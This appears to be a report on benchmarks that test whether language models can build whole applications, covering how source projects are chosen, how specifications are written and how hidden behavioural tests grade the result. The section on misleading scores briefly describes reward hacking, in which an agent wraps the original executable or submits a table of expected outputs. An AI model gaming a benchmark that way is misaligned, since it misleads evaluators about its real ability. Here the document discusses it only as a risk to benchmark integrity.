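# Benchmarks for Autonomous Application Development by Language Models

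## What an application-development benchmark asks a model to do

An application-development benchmark is a standard test of whether a language model can write a complete piece of software by itself. The model receives a description of what the software should do and writes all the code. Evaluators then run the software and check how it behaves. Some benchmarks require command-line programs, which users operate by typing commands. Others require phone apps, web applications, or libraries (collections of code that other programmers build on). The main examples appeared between October 2025 and November 2026.

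Most application-development benchmarks draw their tasks from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Grading a program requires knowing the right behaviour in hundreds of situations, and writing it all down by hand is slow. Running a program that already works and recording what it does takes far less effort. The *source project* is the existing program or app behind a task. The *reference program* is the working original, whose behaviour counts as the right answer.

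### One task from start to finish

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 such tasks. One of its source projects is jq, a small tool that extracts parts of data files in the JSON format.

The code of jq sits in a repository, a public folder on the website GitHub that also holds the project's tests, its documentation and the history of its changes. The first job is to compile the code, which turns the text that programmers wrote into an executable, a file the computer can run. That executable is the reference program. The designers then strip out the source code and the tests, and copy only the executable and the documentation to a clean machine. (Yang and colleagues had an AI system do most of this.)

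The *specification* is everything the designers tell or show the model about what to build. ProgramBench is unusual in letting the model run the reference program and watch what it does. In other benchmarks, the specification may be a long requirements document or a few sentences in a customer's words.

The model works as an *agent*, which means it repeatedly runs commands, reads the results, edits files and chooses its next step without human involvement. Because a language model only produces text, it needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, returns results and enforces limits. Yang and colleagues chose a minimal scaffold so that differences in score would come from the models rather than the scaffold, and they capped each run at 1,000 steps and six hours. The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off virtual computer. Theirs has no internet connection, because the agent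 could otherwise look up the source code of jq.

Not every benchmark uses an agent. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAL-Bench, which has the model write an entire repository in one pass so that the scaffold's quality doesn't affect the comparison. The drawback is that the model can't run its code and fix what breaks, as most people would have it do.

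Within its limits, the ProgramBench agent chooses the programming language, how to divide the code into files, how to store the data and how to handle errors. It doesn't have to make the same choices as the original program. For example, jq is written in C, but a Python version would be equally acceptable. When the agent finishes, it leaves its source code and a build script, which is a list of commands that turns the code into an executable. Together these form the *submission*, the complete code a model hands in for one attempt at one task.

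To grade the model's work, the operators run the build script and then run *hidden tests* on the resulting program. The model never sees these tests while it works. Each test gives the new program some input and compares its output with the reference program's. For jq, a test might supply a record containing the name "Ada" and ask for the name field. It would end with an *assertion*, a statement of the expected result, which in this case is that the program prints "Ada" and nothing more. Another test might supply a damaged file and require an error message. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per task, and the largest task has 14,645.

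*MirrorCode*, a benchmark of 25 programs that the research organisation Epoch AI built with the evaluation group METR, also withholds some of its tests. This matters because a model that had seen them all could submit a table of the expected outputs instead of a working program.

A submission's *test pass rate* is the share of a task's tests that it passes. A task counts as *resolved* only if the submission passes every test. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks solved when each attempt is scored separately, rather than taking the best of several. The choice of measure matters a lot because a program can pass nearly all its tests and still have a serious fault. Yang and colleagues treat the test pass rate as useful only for comparing models, and report resolved tasks as their main result.

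Two problems can make a score misleading even when the tests are carefully written. One is *contamination*, the presence of a task's answer in the model's training data. This is a persistent risk for open-source projects, because training data collected from the internet probably includes the original source code. The other is *reward hacking*, getting a good score without doing the intended task. For example, an agent could wrap the original executable in a few lines of code and submit that as its own work.

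### Unit tests and behavioural tests

Programmers mostly check their own code with *unit tests*. A unit test calls a named function in the code and checks what it returns. For example, a unit test for a calendar program might call a function named `parse_date` with the text "3 May" and check that it returns the third day of the fifth month. If a model writes an equally good calendar but names the function `read_date`, the test fails, even though no user could notice the difference.

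Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how Epoch runs a widely used benchmark of code repairs, warns that a model can reorganise code in a conceptually correct way and still fail because it renamed a function or returned the data in a different structure.

A *behavioural test* runs the finished software and checks only what it does. The jq tests above are examples. As Yang and colleagues point out, a submission can pass even if it uses different algorithms or a different programming language from the original.

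Benchmark designers who use unit tests have to specify the names of the functions those tests call. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks built from 24 Python repositories, and each task lists the exact functions that the tests will call, with their inputs and outputs. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) requires a model to write a whole Python library starting from an empty folder, and grades the result with the project's own unit tests. Its human annotators had to describe every function those tests use, since a single omission could make the task impossible. Both benchmarks fairly test whether a model can write working code, but listing every function settles much of the design in advance, and design is a large part of what distinguishes building a program from filling in its functions.

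Testing the behaviour of software with a screen means operating its interface, such as by pressing buttons. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) use a *browser grader*, an AI agent that uses a finished web app as a person would and judges whether it works. They chose it over an ordinary test script, which finds each button by a fixed label in the page's code, because two good apps will rarely share those labels.

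Some benchmarks fall between the two kinds of test. *AppForge* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests Android apps by operating them from outside, but it does this with scripts, so its specification has to give the model the internal names of the buttons. Pan and colleagues describe RAL-Bench's tests as black-box, meaning that they ignore the internals, but many of its source projects are libraries, which can only be used by calling their functions. The model is therefore given the names of the expected modules and packages (the units into which Python code is divided). It is probably better to classify benchmarks by how much their tests depend on the code's organisation. Tests that run a command-line program or operate an app through a browser depend on it hardly at all.

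### From single functions to whole programs

Early code benchmarks used much smaller tasks. In HumanEval, from 2021, a model writes one function from a short description, and unit tests check the result. The model can solve each problem without seeing any other code.

SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues published in 2024, moved to real projects. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 open-source Python repositories. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) counts 850 from one of them, the web framework Django. For each problem, the model gets the repository and an issue, which is a written report of a fault or a request for a change, and must edit the code to resolve it. Unit tests then check that the issue is resolved and that the edit hasn't broken anything that worked before. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems. According to Epoch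 AI, 93 software developers took part in the review behind it, with three developers checking each problem for a clear description and fair tests.

Scores on this benchmark then rose from below 10% to over 70% within a year, according to Zhou and colleagues. Willison reports that the best result on the official leaderboard in February 2026 was 76.8%. By 1 September 2026, the best result in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the results page of a company that evaluates models, was 97.00%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed at 96.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. These runs used the same bare scaffold as the February leaderboard, so the gain is unlikely to come from better tools around the model. A separate table in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) has nearly the same figures, 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

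Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated, which seems right. A score of 97% leaves 15 of the 500 problems unsolved, while Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the problems, or 25 to 50, contain errors. At that level, a one-point difference between two models is very weak evidence of which is the better programmer.

Saturation was only one reason researchers moved on to whole programs. Most SWE-bench problems are also short, with 455 of the 500 taking less than an hour in Vals AI's breakdown by completion time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that only about 18–22% of the problems ask for a new feature, and the rest are mostly repairs. In every problem, someone else has already designed the software, so the model inherits the file layout, data structures and conventions, and has to find the right place for a small change.

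Someone who asks for a new app starts with none of this. Ran and colleagues stress that the parts of an application have to work together and keep their data consistent over time, which no test of a single function can show. Tran and colleagues consider a user who cannot program and so cannot fix the model's mistakes. Replit already serves such users with a platform that builds software from plain-language requests, and it developed its own benchmark with outside researchers. The tasks in *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) are derived from records of real use and state only what a user would want, with no constraints on the code.

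Its successor, *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), replaces the single complete request with a series of feature requests. Its 17 web products grow through 241 of these requests, as real products do, and the browser grader judges each product only at the end. Benchmarks made from libraries have moved in the same direction. *NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifies each library feature by feature, and its source projects have a median of 74,000 lines of code.

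The table lists the eight benchmarks most important to the rest of this report. Those labeled "open source" take their tasks from existing open-source projects, and those labeled "invented" use products that the benchmark's designers made up.

| Benchmark | Date | Origin | Source of tasks | What the model gets | How the result is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppForge | October 2025 | Open source | Android apps from the F-Droid catalogue | Feature descriptions with button names | Scripted use on a simulated phone |
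| NL2Repo-Bench | December 2025 | Open source | 104 Python libraries | One long requirements document | The project's own unit tests |
| FeatureBench | February 2026 | Open source | Features of 24 Python projects | Description and exact function signatures | The project's own unit tests |
| RAL-Bench | February 2026 | Open source | 38 Python projects | Short requirement and module names | Black-box tests and quality measures |
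| ProgramBench | May 2026 | Open source | 200 compiled programs | The executable and its documentation | Hidden behavioural tests |
| MirrorCode | 2026 | Open source | 25 programs | A program to reimplement, source code withheld | Exact match of output |
| Vibe Code Bench | 2026 | Invented | 100 web-app ideas | Plain-language specification | Browser grader |
| ViBench 2.0 | November 2026 | Invented | 17 products modelled on well-known software | Successive feature requests | Browser grader |

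Two rows fit their labels only loosely. Some FeatureBench tasks have the model add a feature to an existing repository, and only the harder level has it build the same feature from scratch, so the benchmark falls about halfway between SWE-bench and the others. The products in ViBench 2.0 are new, but they imitate widely used software, so a model can roughly predict how they should behave before it receives the first request.

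The apps in Vibe Code Bench are invented, so there is no reference program to show what each one should do. Each app has a written specification instead, and human reviewers checked the tests line by line to make sure they required nothing the specification had left out. Vibe Code Bench also lets the agent browse the web while it works, because there is no original source code for it to find.

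## Choosing the open-source projects

Designers choose a benchmark's source projects before writing any tests, and they reject many candidates for practical reasons. Those reasons largely determine what kind of programming the benchmark measures.

### What a source project must offer

The code has to build on a clean machine, which can be difficult because projects often rely on other software that their instructions leave out. Compiling was usually the most expensive job that Yang and colleagues gave their AI agent for each ProgramBench project. They capped spending at $3 per job, which presumably excluded projects that were very hard to build.

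The program also has to behave the same way every time, since the tests treat its output as the right answer. Yang and colleagues ran each test against the original program several times and removed any that didn't pass consistently, but kept the project. Their collection includes cmatrix, a screensaver that fills the terminal with falling characters. If the characters fall at random, the tests can only cover the rest of the program, such as its options and error messages.

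Arithmetic is a subtler source of variation. A rewritten version of GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules, can differ from the original in the final digits of its output if it adds the same numbers in a different order. Yang and colleagues found five projects where precision or rounding might affect the output. They inspected those projects' tests by hand and found none that depended on either.

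The model needs a way to learn what the program does, so documentation matters too. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 projects and found no supported behaviour that a model would have been unable to discover.

Code on a public website still belongs to whoever wrote it, so a benchmark needs permission to distribute copies. Open-source licences give that permission, usually with conditions. F-Droid, the catalogue AppForge draws on, admits only open-source apps, which settles most of the question of permission in advance. Another approach is to distribute as little code as possible. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark of 186 projects in which the reference solution typically downloads a fixed version of the original code from GitHub. The main reason is probably convenience, but the benchmark also contains less of other people's code as a result.

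### Ranking, sampling and picking by hand

For AppForge, Ran and colleagues start with F-Droid apps that have been updated since 2022 and are written mainly in Java or Kotlin, the usual Android languages. Each app must also have at least 50 stars on GitHub (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and 10 forks (copies that other programmers have made to work on). The researchers then rank the apps that qualify by popularity, complexity, diversity and how recently they were updated.

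A language model then scores each remaining app from 1 to 5 on how easy its code is to understand, how consistently it behaves, how many kinds of device it suits, and how quickly it can be built and tested. The average of these four scores is the app's quality rating. Half of the rating therefore depends on how convenient the app is to test, which is sensible for a benchmark but has little to do with what users want.

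A separate difficulty ranking combines the model's complexity score with the size of the code and the number of activities, which are roughly the app's screens. Ran and colleagues take the top 40 apps at each difficulty level, or 200 seed apps in all. An AI agent operates each app and records what happens, and a language model turns the recordings into tasks and tests. Five Android developers with a combined 30 years of experience then review every task until they agree on it. This process produced 101 tasks, so at least 99 of the seed apps yielded no final task.

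Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, used random sampling for their own benchmark, E2EDevBench. Its 50 projects come from PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install each other's packages. The selection has four stages:

1. A set of rules keeps packages with more than five source files, a reasonable ratio of code to comments, and tests written for pytest, a common Python testing tool.
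2. A language model removes trivial packages, those that need software that is hard to obtain, and those that call outside services.
3. A script builds each remaining package in a sealed environment and runs its original tests.
4. The designers draw ten packages at random from each quarter, from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

The dates are meant to limit contamination, because a model can't have memorised code that didn't exist when its training data was collected. That protection weakens as models are trained on newer data, and it has probably gone for most models released in 2026. Random sampling has a more lasting benefit, because the 50 packages should resemble the whole pool that passed the filters. AppForge, by contrast, selected the highest-scoring apps as its seeds.

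ProgramBench has the loosest rules. Yang and colleagues require only that a repository produce a standalone executable, and they look for projects in compiled languages because these usually do. A project doesn't need its own tests because they create new ones by running the program. Of the 200 projects they chose, 59 had no test suite, so E2EDevBench's first stage would have removed them.

MirrorCode relied more on human judgement, at least at first. According to Yang and colleagues, its designers vetted four early programs by hand for whether a human engineer could feasibly rebuild them under similar constraints. They favoured programs whose documentation and behaviour came close to a specification, so that the task wouldn't turn into reverse engineering. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June, and it now has 25 programs.

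Yang and colleagues decided against this kind of vetting because they had found that people disagree about which details of a program are meaningful and which are accidents of the code. For example, the eighth decimal place is noise in some programs but essential in one that plots a satellite's path. They count any repeatable behaviour, because the model can always run the original program to check it. This reason is fair, but it shows only that the information is available. They ran no formal study with human programmers, and they guess that an average task would take a person or team days, weeks or months.

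### What the collections contain

The table compares the three collections with the fullest published statistics. The figures for AppForge describe its seed apps.

| | AppForge | ProgramBench | E2E-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 200 | 186 |
| Median lines of code | 4,530 | 8,635 | 7,360 |
| Spread of lines | 194 to 53,000 | 212 to 2,701,283 | 2,398 to 25,457 (middle 80%) |
| GitHub stars | At least 50 | Median 2,124 | Median 776 |
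| Languages | Java, Kotlin | Mostly Rust, Go, C and C++ | 11 languages, 55% Python |

These projects are small, but much larger than those in earlier benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues criticise DevEval and ProjectEval, whose reference programs typically have only 300–400 lines.

Ran and colleagues class 37% of AppForge's tasks as beginner (one main screen and basic Android features), 48% as intermediate and 15% as advanced. The conference version of the paper, *From Assistant to Independent Developer* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2026), shows 15 of F-Droid's categories, including games, money, navigation, security, and phone and text messaging. The tasks also fall into overlapping groups by function. User interaction, such as gestures and checking typed input, is part of 94% of them. About 63% use other phone features, such as hardware or permissions, 40% centre on screen layout, and 32% involve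 stored data, background work or outside services.

The size of a seed app is a poor guide to the size of the task, because the model only has to build the features in the description. Ran and colleagues give the example of a location-sharing app whose description lists a single feature.

ProgramBench's projects have between 1 and 422 contributors, with a median of 22. Their repositories are between 0.3 and 17.8 years old, with a median of 7.9 years. These figures understate the history of the older programs. GitHub opened in 2008, but the programming language PHP, whose interpreter is one of the tasks, dates from 1995. The file compressor 7-Zip dates from 1999, but its repository records only 13 changes.

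Yang and colleagues also give each project a difficulty score:

difficulty = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + dependencies) − 2

Dependencies are the outside packages the program needs to run. Ten times as much code adds one point to the score. A 212-line project with three dependencies scores 0.93, while a typical medium project, with about 8,000 lines and three dependencies, scores 2.5. There are 28 easy projects (scoring below 2), 143 medium ones and 29 hard ones (4 or above).

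The score is crude, though, because it counts no dependencies for 22 projects with unusual build systems. FFmpeg, which converts almost any audio or video format into any other, is apparently one of them. It should surely score higher than lazygit, a terminal interface for the version-control tool Git, but its score is 4.2, well below lazygit's 5.3.

FFmpeg has 1.8 million lines in the paper's difficulty calculation but 486,000 in its analysis of test coverage, which leaves out dependencies. Dependencies may also inflate the 2.7 million lines at the top of the range, so the median is a safer guide to project size.

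MirrorCode's programs include Unix utilities, data-query tools, interpreters, and software for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Epoch AI sorts them into small, medium and large, and its leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large ones. Each program therefore counts for nearly 7% of a model's score, so the choice of programs matters far more than in ProgramBench. One of the programs, the bioinformatics toolkit gotree, has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would take 2–17 weeks to rebuild it.

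### What the filters leave out

Graphical programs are the most obvious omission. MirrorCode checks text output, and ProgramBench checks text output and files, so neither has a natural way to grade a photo editor. ProgramBench does include programs that draw menus inside a terminal, such as lazygit and the system monitor htop. AppForge is the main exception among the open-source benchmarks because it covers Android apps, which are graphical.

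Most networked services are excluded too. Yang and colleagues rejected three programs that compiled but were useless without the internet: a chess program that finds opponents through the website Lichess, a Wikipedia reader, and a tool that downloads other tools from GitHub. They kept another 18 networking tools because a test can run a small server on the same machine for them to connect to. A local server can check whether a program sends a correct request, but it behaves much less like a real service, which may slow down, change its rules or return an incomplete response. Handling those problems is a large part of writing networked software.

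A rule that output must repeat exactly tends to exclude programs whose output depends on chance, the time of day or the order in which processes finish. Some filtering also happens within a project, where it is harder to see. Ding and colleagues let the engineers who prepare E2E-SWE tasks leave out functions that can't be tested, or that would add only trivial requirements, if they justify the omission. The task may then lack some of the original project's most troublesome parts, even though the table counts all of the original code.

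The selection excludes private business software, such as systems for payroll, hospital records and insurance claims, because its code isn't public. Much of the difficulty in such software comes from rules set by tax law, contracts and a particular company's practices. Neither an outsider nor a model can work out those rules by running the program and reading its manual.

### Inventing the product instead

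Vibe Code Bench fills some of these gaps by using invented products. Tran and colleagues took ideas from consumer apps, start-up proposals, consulting case studies and the tools that companies commonly need internally. They expanded each idea automatically into a short specification, which product managers and software engineers then corrected. Of the 100 apps, 24 are for personal use, such as a habit tracker; 45 are products that a start-up founder might build, such as a service for reserving parking spaces; and 31 are company tools, such as one for approving purchase requests. Twenty-eight of the apps have to take payments, send email or both, using test versions of those services.

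An application invented for the benchmark is much closer to what a small business might ask for, and a model can't have memorised its code. But when the designers overlook a case, there is no reference program to show what should happen. The specification of an invented parking app is also likely to be cleaner and shallower than a real one, because no users have reported problems with it. The behaviour of jq, by contrast, reflects years of complaints from people who gave it unusual files.

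Some invented products are based on existing software. ViBench 2.0 imitates well-known products. The first ViBench's requirements were inspired by anonymised versions of apps that Replit's users had already built, according to *Vibe Check* by Georgian, the investment firm that helped create the benchmark. Using such apps seems a good compromise, because somebody wanted each one enough to build it, and its code is much less likely than jq's to have been copied widely online.

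Existing open-source programs are among the best choices for checking whether a program is correct in hundreds of unusual cases. The invented products are a more convincing test of whether a model can serve a customer who can't program, although they provide less evidence about what counts as correct.

### Whether small, popular projects stand for software in general

Ran and colleagues argue that Android is highly representative of real-world development because it has over 2.6 million apps. But AppForge draws on F-Droid, which has only a small fraction of those apps, and favours the popular, tidy ones. Yang and colleagues point to the wide range of project sizes, ages and team sizes in ProgramBench, and see no bias in those statistics beyond the need for an executable.

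The projects are varied but not representative. Of the 200, 79 are command-line utilities and 60 are developer tools, so about 70% of the benchmark is software that programmers wrote largely for people like themselves. Their developers usually know exactly what they want, and their users are willing to read a manual. Both are less likely to be true of a booking system for a clinic.

Many of the tasks also resemble one another. ProgramBench has at least four programs that show what is using disk space (dust, dua-cli, gdu and parallel-disk-usage) and several terminal file managers. A model that can build one program of a given kind can probably build the others, so the 200 tasks provide less evidence about a model's ability than 200 unrelated tasks would.

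Choosing well-documented projects introduces another bias. Yang and colleagues defend the fairness of their tasks partly by noting that well-maintained programs describe their features thoroughly. This defence is reasonable, but plenty of software in daily use is poorly maintained and has a manual that is years out of date, and working out what the software is supposed to do can be the hardest part of replacing it.

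The chosen projects are easier than ordinary software in some ways and harder in others, so subtracting a few points from a score won't correct for the bias. Rebuilding the PHP interpreter is harder than most jobs that a business would pay for, and matching an existing program's output exactly is a stricter standard than most customers apply.

There is little direct evidence on how well results carry over. In a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a writer speaking for METR says that the MirrorCode tasks turned out to be less representative of the tasks METR already used. METR's earlier tasks are also only one selection of software work, so the comment doesn't show which set is closer to ordinary programming.

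Mercor (2026) tested eight models on building clones of existing products. The models passed 79% of the tests of authentication, such as logging in, but only 50% of those involving several things happening at once and 43% of those involving dates and times. Mercor concludes that strong results on repository-based benchmarks may overstate how reliably models can build complete products. Its figures don't prove this, since they come from a different set of tests, and Mercor was promoting its own benchmark. But they are consistent with models handling features that are similar in every product better than rules specific to one.

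All this limits what a success shows. A model that rebuilds gotree has written a substantial scientific tool, but it could consult a working copy whenever it was unsure, which it could not do if someone commissioned a booking system for a clinic.

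## Writing the specification the model receives

After choosing a source project, the designers decide how much to tell the model about it. A specification can fix how the code is organised, including which functions exist and what they are called, and it can fix how the finished software behaves. These two choices are largely independent. ProgramBench, for example, places no constraints on the code but specifies the behaviour almost to the last character of output.

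Suppose the source project is a notes app with a bin. When a user deletes a note, the app moves it to the bin and keeps it there for 30 days. If the user restores the note, the app returns it to its old folder and displays the message "Note restored". Each form of specification below could describe this feature, and they appear roughly in order of how much they constrain the code.

### Skeletons, diagrams and written descriptions

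The most prescriptive form is a skeleton, which is the original code with the contents of its functions removed. Commit0, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, uses skeletons of 54 Python libraries. Yang and colleagues explain that designers usually make skeletons automatically, with a tool that recognises the structure of Python code and deletes the inside of each function. The model fills in the blanks, and its score is the share of the library's original tests that it passes. For the notes app, a model might find this:

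```python
class Bin:
    def restore_note(self, note_id: int) -> bool:
        """Put a note back in its old folder.
        Return False if the note is not in the bin."""
        pass
```

The model has to work out how to find the note, remember its old folder and apply the 30-day limit. Somebody else has already decided that the bin is a separate part of the program, that every note has a number, and that a failed attempt returns `False` instead of stopping the program with an error. A library contains hundreds of small decisions like these.

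DevBench, which Li and colleagues also published in 2024, puts the description in separate documents. According to Yang and colleagues, the model receives product requirement documents, which explain what the software should do for its users, and UML diagrams, which use a standard notation to show a program's parts and how they connect. For the notes app, the requirements would explain the bin and the 30-day limit. A diagram might show one box for notes and another for the bin, with `restore_note` listed among the bin's functions. The model would write the code for each part but wouldn't decide how to divide the program into parts.

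NL2Repo-Bench describes the project's structure in prose, so the agent has to create the folders and files. The document for the notes app would still need to state that a function named `restore_note` takes a note's number and returns true or false, because the project's own tests call it. FeatureBench provides function signatures for the same purpose. RAL-Bench gives only a short requirement and the names of the modules, so the model has to infer more.

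Yang and colleagues argue that Commit0, DevBench and NL2Repo-Bench do not test whether a model can divide a program into sensible parts, because the model fills in functions and classes that somebody else has defined. This is fair for Commit0 but a little harsh on NL2Repo-Bench. The document that NL2Repo-Bench gives the model has to describe the functions that the tests call, but the model still designs the functions that only the library's own code uses, and a library usually contains many of these.

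Written descriptions become harder to manage as libraries grow, because the requirements depend on one another. *NL2Repo-Pro* handles this with an overview document and a separate specification for each feature. The overview arranges the features in layers, with each layer building on those below it. In the notes app, storing notes would come first, then deleting them, then restoring them. The benchmark uses this format for 150 tasks in five programming languages. The format probably makes a very long specification much easier to follow, but it also gives the model part of the design, which a developer starting from nothing would have to work out.

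### Feature descriptions with test steps

AppForge's specifications fix the parts of the app that the tests touch and leave most of the code open. The input that Ran and colleagues give the model has three components. For the notes app, they might look like this:

- **Features:** "The user can restore a deleted note. The button that opens the bin has the resource-id `btn_bin`, and the button that restores a note has the resource-id `btn_restore`."
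- **Test cases:** "Create a note called Shopping and delete it. Tap `btn_bin`, then `btn_restore`. Go back to the main screen. The note called Shopping should be there."
- **Constraints:** "The app must run on Android 12. Return the files in JSON format."

A resource-id is a screen element's internal name, which users never see. The prompt requires the model to match these names exactly, along with any button text in the description. The model starts from an empty app template and decides how the screens look, how to store the notes and how to divide up the code. But the test steps determine whether the bin has its own screen and how a user gets there.

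These descriptions are so closely tied to the tests because Ran and colleagues take the unusual step of creating the tests before the final descriptions. Their first summaries, based on each app's documentation, are deliberately general and may be ambiguous. A language model then turns recordings of the original app in use into test scripts and writes the final description from those scripts. If an element in the original app has no clear label, the model makes up a resource-id for it.

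Writing the description last helps make the tests fair, since everything a script checks should also appear in the description. But the description may cover little else. No recording of the notes app would last 30 days, so the test scripts might never check the 30-day limit. An app that kept deleted notes forever would then pass. The model also knows roughly what the tests will do, even without seeing the scripts. Ran and colleagues expect any model or human developer who follows a description to produce a functionally equivalent app. That is plausible for the steps in the description, but two apps could agree on all of those steps and differ in almost everything else.

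Even a specification this detailed assumes some background knowledge. Since Android 12, an app's configuration file has had to state whether other apps may open certain parts of the app. None of GPT-4.1's 101 first attempts compiled, and omitting this statement was the reason for about 73 of the failures. After the model was given the compiler's error messages, that number fell to about four. Leaving such a rule out of the specification seems reasonable, because a client wouldn't mention it to an Android developer either.

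### A program that the model can run but not read

ProgramBench gives the model an executable and its user documentation, from which an AI agent has removed any details of how the program works internally. Yang and colleagues set the file's permissions so that the model can run the executable but can't read it. They also instruct the model not to use tools that translate a program back into readable code or record its requests to the operating system. The model may only use the program by typing commands and looking at the results.

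Suppose the notes app runs in a terminal. The model would probably begin with `notes --help`, which lists the commands, including `delete` and `restore`. It could create a note, delete it, restore it and see the message "Note restored". It might then try to restore the same note again to see the error message, or delete a note's folder before restoring the note to find out where it goes. The model can implement the app in any way, but the wording of its messages must match the original because a test may compare the outputs.

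*ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task revision of the benchmark by the company Vetto, describes the documentation as only part of the specification. The agent has to find the rest by guessing how the original program behaves, building that behaviour, comparing its own program with the original and correcting its guess. The four models that Yang and colleagues examined most closely spent between 23% and 34% of their turns on the original program. GPT-5.4 ran a median of 17 commands per task, so it probably used only four to six of them to investigate the original, although a single command can run a program several times.

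The model can't investigate some behaviour without a suitable file to try it on. Yang and colleagues therefore supply images, audio, spreadsheets and files in a program's own format if the tests use them. They don't supply files in common text formats, because they expect the model to write its own. If the notes app could import notes from an unusual format, the model would get a sample file. The sample would also be a useful hint because it would come from the tests.

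MirrorCode follows the same principle. Epoch AI withholds only some of its tests, so the others apparently serve as worked examples. The benchmark also fixes the programming language. For its leaderboard, models rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go, which is mainstream, and Ada, which has relatively little code to learn from. A model building the notes app in MirrorCode would therefore have one fewer major decision to make than in ProgramBench.

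### Requests that arrive one at a time

Catasta's ViBench 2.0 specifies the least about the code, and usually less about the behaviour than other benchmarks do. Each product grows through an average of 14 feature requests. For the notes app, the first request might be for a place to keep notes, and the fifth might be for a way to delete them. The ninth might be, "I deleted a note by accident. Please let me get deleted notes back." The model decides whether to add a bin or an undo button, how long to keep deleted notes and what messages to display.

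The order of the requests matters because the model must build on its earlier choices. If it responded to the fifth request by erasing notes permanently, it would have to change how the app stores them to meet the ninth, which involves restoring deleted notes. A single complete specification would have included restoration from the start, and a competent model would have planned for it. Of the forms described here, only staged requests test whether a design can accommodate needs that nobody mentioned at first. The first ViBench, by Zhong and colleagues, covers part of this by having models both build new apps and add features to existing ones.

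Staged requests can be precise. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) contains 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 dependent steps, and the agent starts each step from the code it wrote in the previous ones. Every step is a full engineering request involving several hours of work. What Lin calls an existing source of truth determines both the instruction and the tests for each step. This format should be less ambiguous than a customer's short requests, while still making the agent deal with the consequences of its own design.

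### What detail gains and what it costs

Designers include so many names because a good submission can otherwise fail for choosing a different one. Each added name removes one possible cause of such failures but leaves the model with one fewer decision to make.

The table shows the likely result of four reasonable choices in the notes app, assuming that the tests cover the feature.

| What the model does differently | Skeleton | AppForge | ProgramBench | ViBench 2.0 |
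|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the function `recover_note` | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gives the restore button another internal name | No button | Fails | No button | Passes |
| Displays "Note recovered" | Passes unless a test checks the text | Passes unless a test checks the text | Fails | Passes |
| Restores the note to the main list, not its old folder | Fails | Fails if the test steps open the folder | Fails | Passes unless a request mentioned folders |

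The first failure in the skeleton column and the AppForge failure over the button would largely be the model's fault, because the specification states both names. If the specification left the names out, it would be much harder to fault the model for the same choices. The score would then partly measure luck, and two equally capable models could score differently because one happened to choose the name `restore_note`.

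Too much detail in a specification is probably a less serious fault than too little. Extra detail narrows what a score measures, but the score is unreliable when tests depend on names the model could not have known. Adding detail is also fairly easy, whereas correcting for a model's guesses afterward is very hard.

ViBench 2.0's browser grader avoids most arbitrary failures, since it can recognise a button marked "Put back" as the restore button. But if the request didn't mention folders, the designers still have to decide in advance whether restoring a note to the wrong folder counts as a failure. When the specification is short, they have to define more of the correct behaviour in the grader.

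### Whether running the original answers every question

Yang and colleagues believe that letting the model run the original program largely avoids the trade-off. They call a test overspecified if it checks a detail that the instructions don't state and the model cannot discover. In ProgramBench, the model can run any test's command on the original program, so they think the model can always find the expected result.

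An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation. Even in the five projects where rounding might have affected the output, the tests mostly check options, file formats and text.

The audit is good evidence that a model can find out which features exist, but weaker evidence that it can find out everything the tests check about them, because a documented command may have undocumented effects. For example, the manual for the notes app might list `restore` without explaining what happens when the old folder already contains a note with the same title. A model would find out only if it tried that case.

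The agent that wrote the tests had a considerable advantage because it could read the original source code. It also had instructions to write tests that ran as many lines of that code as possible. If the notes app had a line that handled duplicate titles, the test writer would see it and could write a test for it. The model rebuilding the app would have to think of the case without seeing the code. It can't try everything, because a program with ten on/off options has 1,024 combinations of them for each input.

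Yang and colleagues accept that some tests may cover such obscure cases, but reply that this makes a task difficult, not impossible, and that careful exploration is one of the skills they want to measure. This reply is mostly convincing. Programmers do need to think of duplicate titles, and the models in the original experiment usually had room to explore further, since the agent chose to submit its work before reaching the limit on time or steps in 98.1% of runs. Still, a test suite based on the source code will contain some cases that even a careful person wouldn't think to try, and for those it is little practical help that the answer is available.

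Vetto also audited the published tasks and says it found problems. Its revised version adds checks for duplicated tests, faulty environments, opportunities to cheat and unfairness. Vetto was promoting this version as a replacement for ProgramBench, and most of these problems have nothing to do with whether a model can discover the right behaviour. They are reasons for caution about ProgramBench's scores, but they do little to undermine this part of ProgramBench's audit.

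If a model rebuilds a program successfully without remembering the original code, that is better evidence than any audit that the specification contains enough information. Epoch AI has such evidence for at least one MirrorCode program, gotree. The best rebuilds passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, so nearly everything the tests checked must have been possible to work out. The remaining test covers an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates, the kind of behaviour that exploration tends to miss.

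### How a client differs from a finished program

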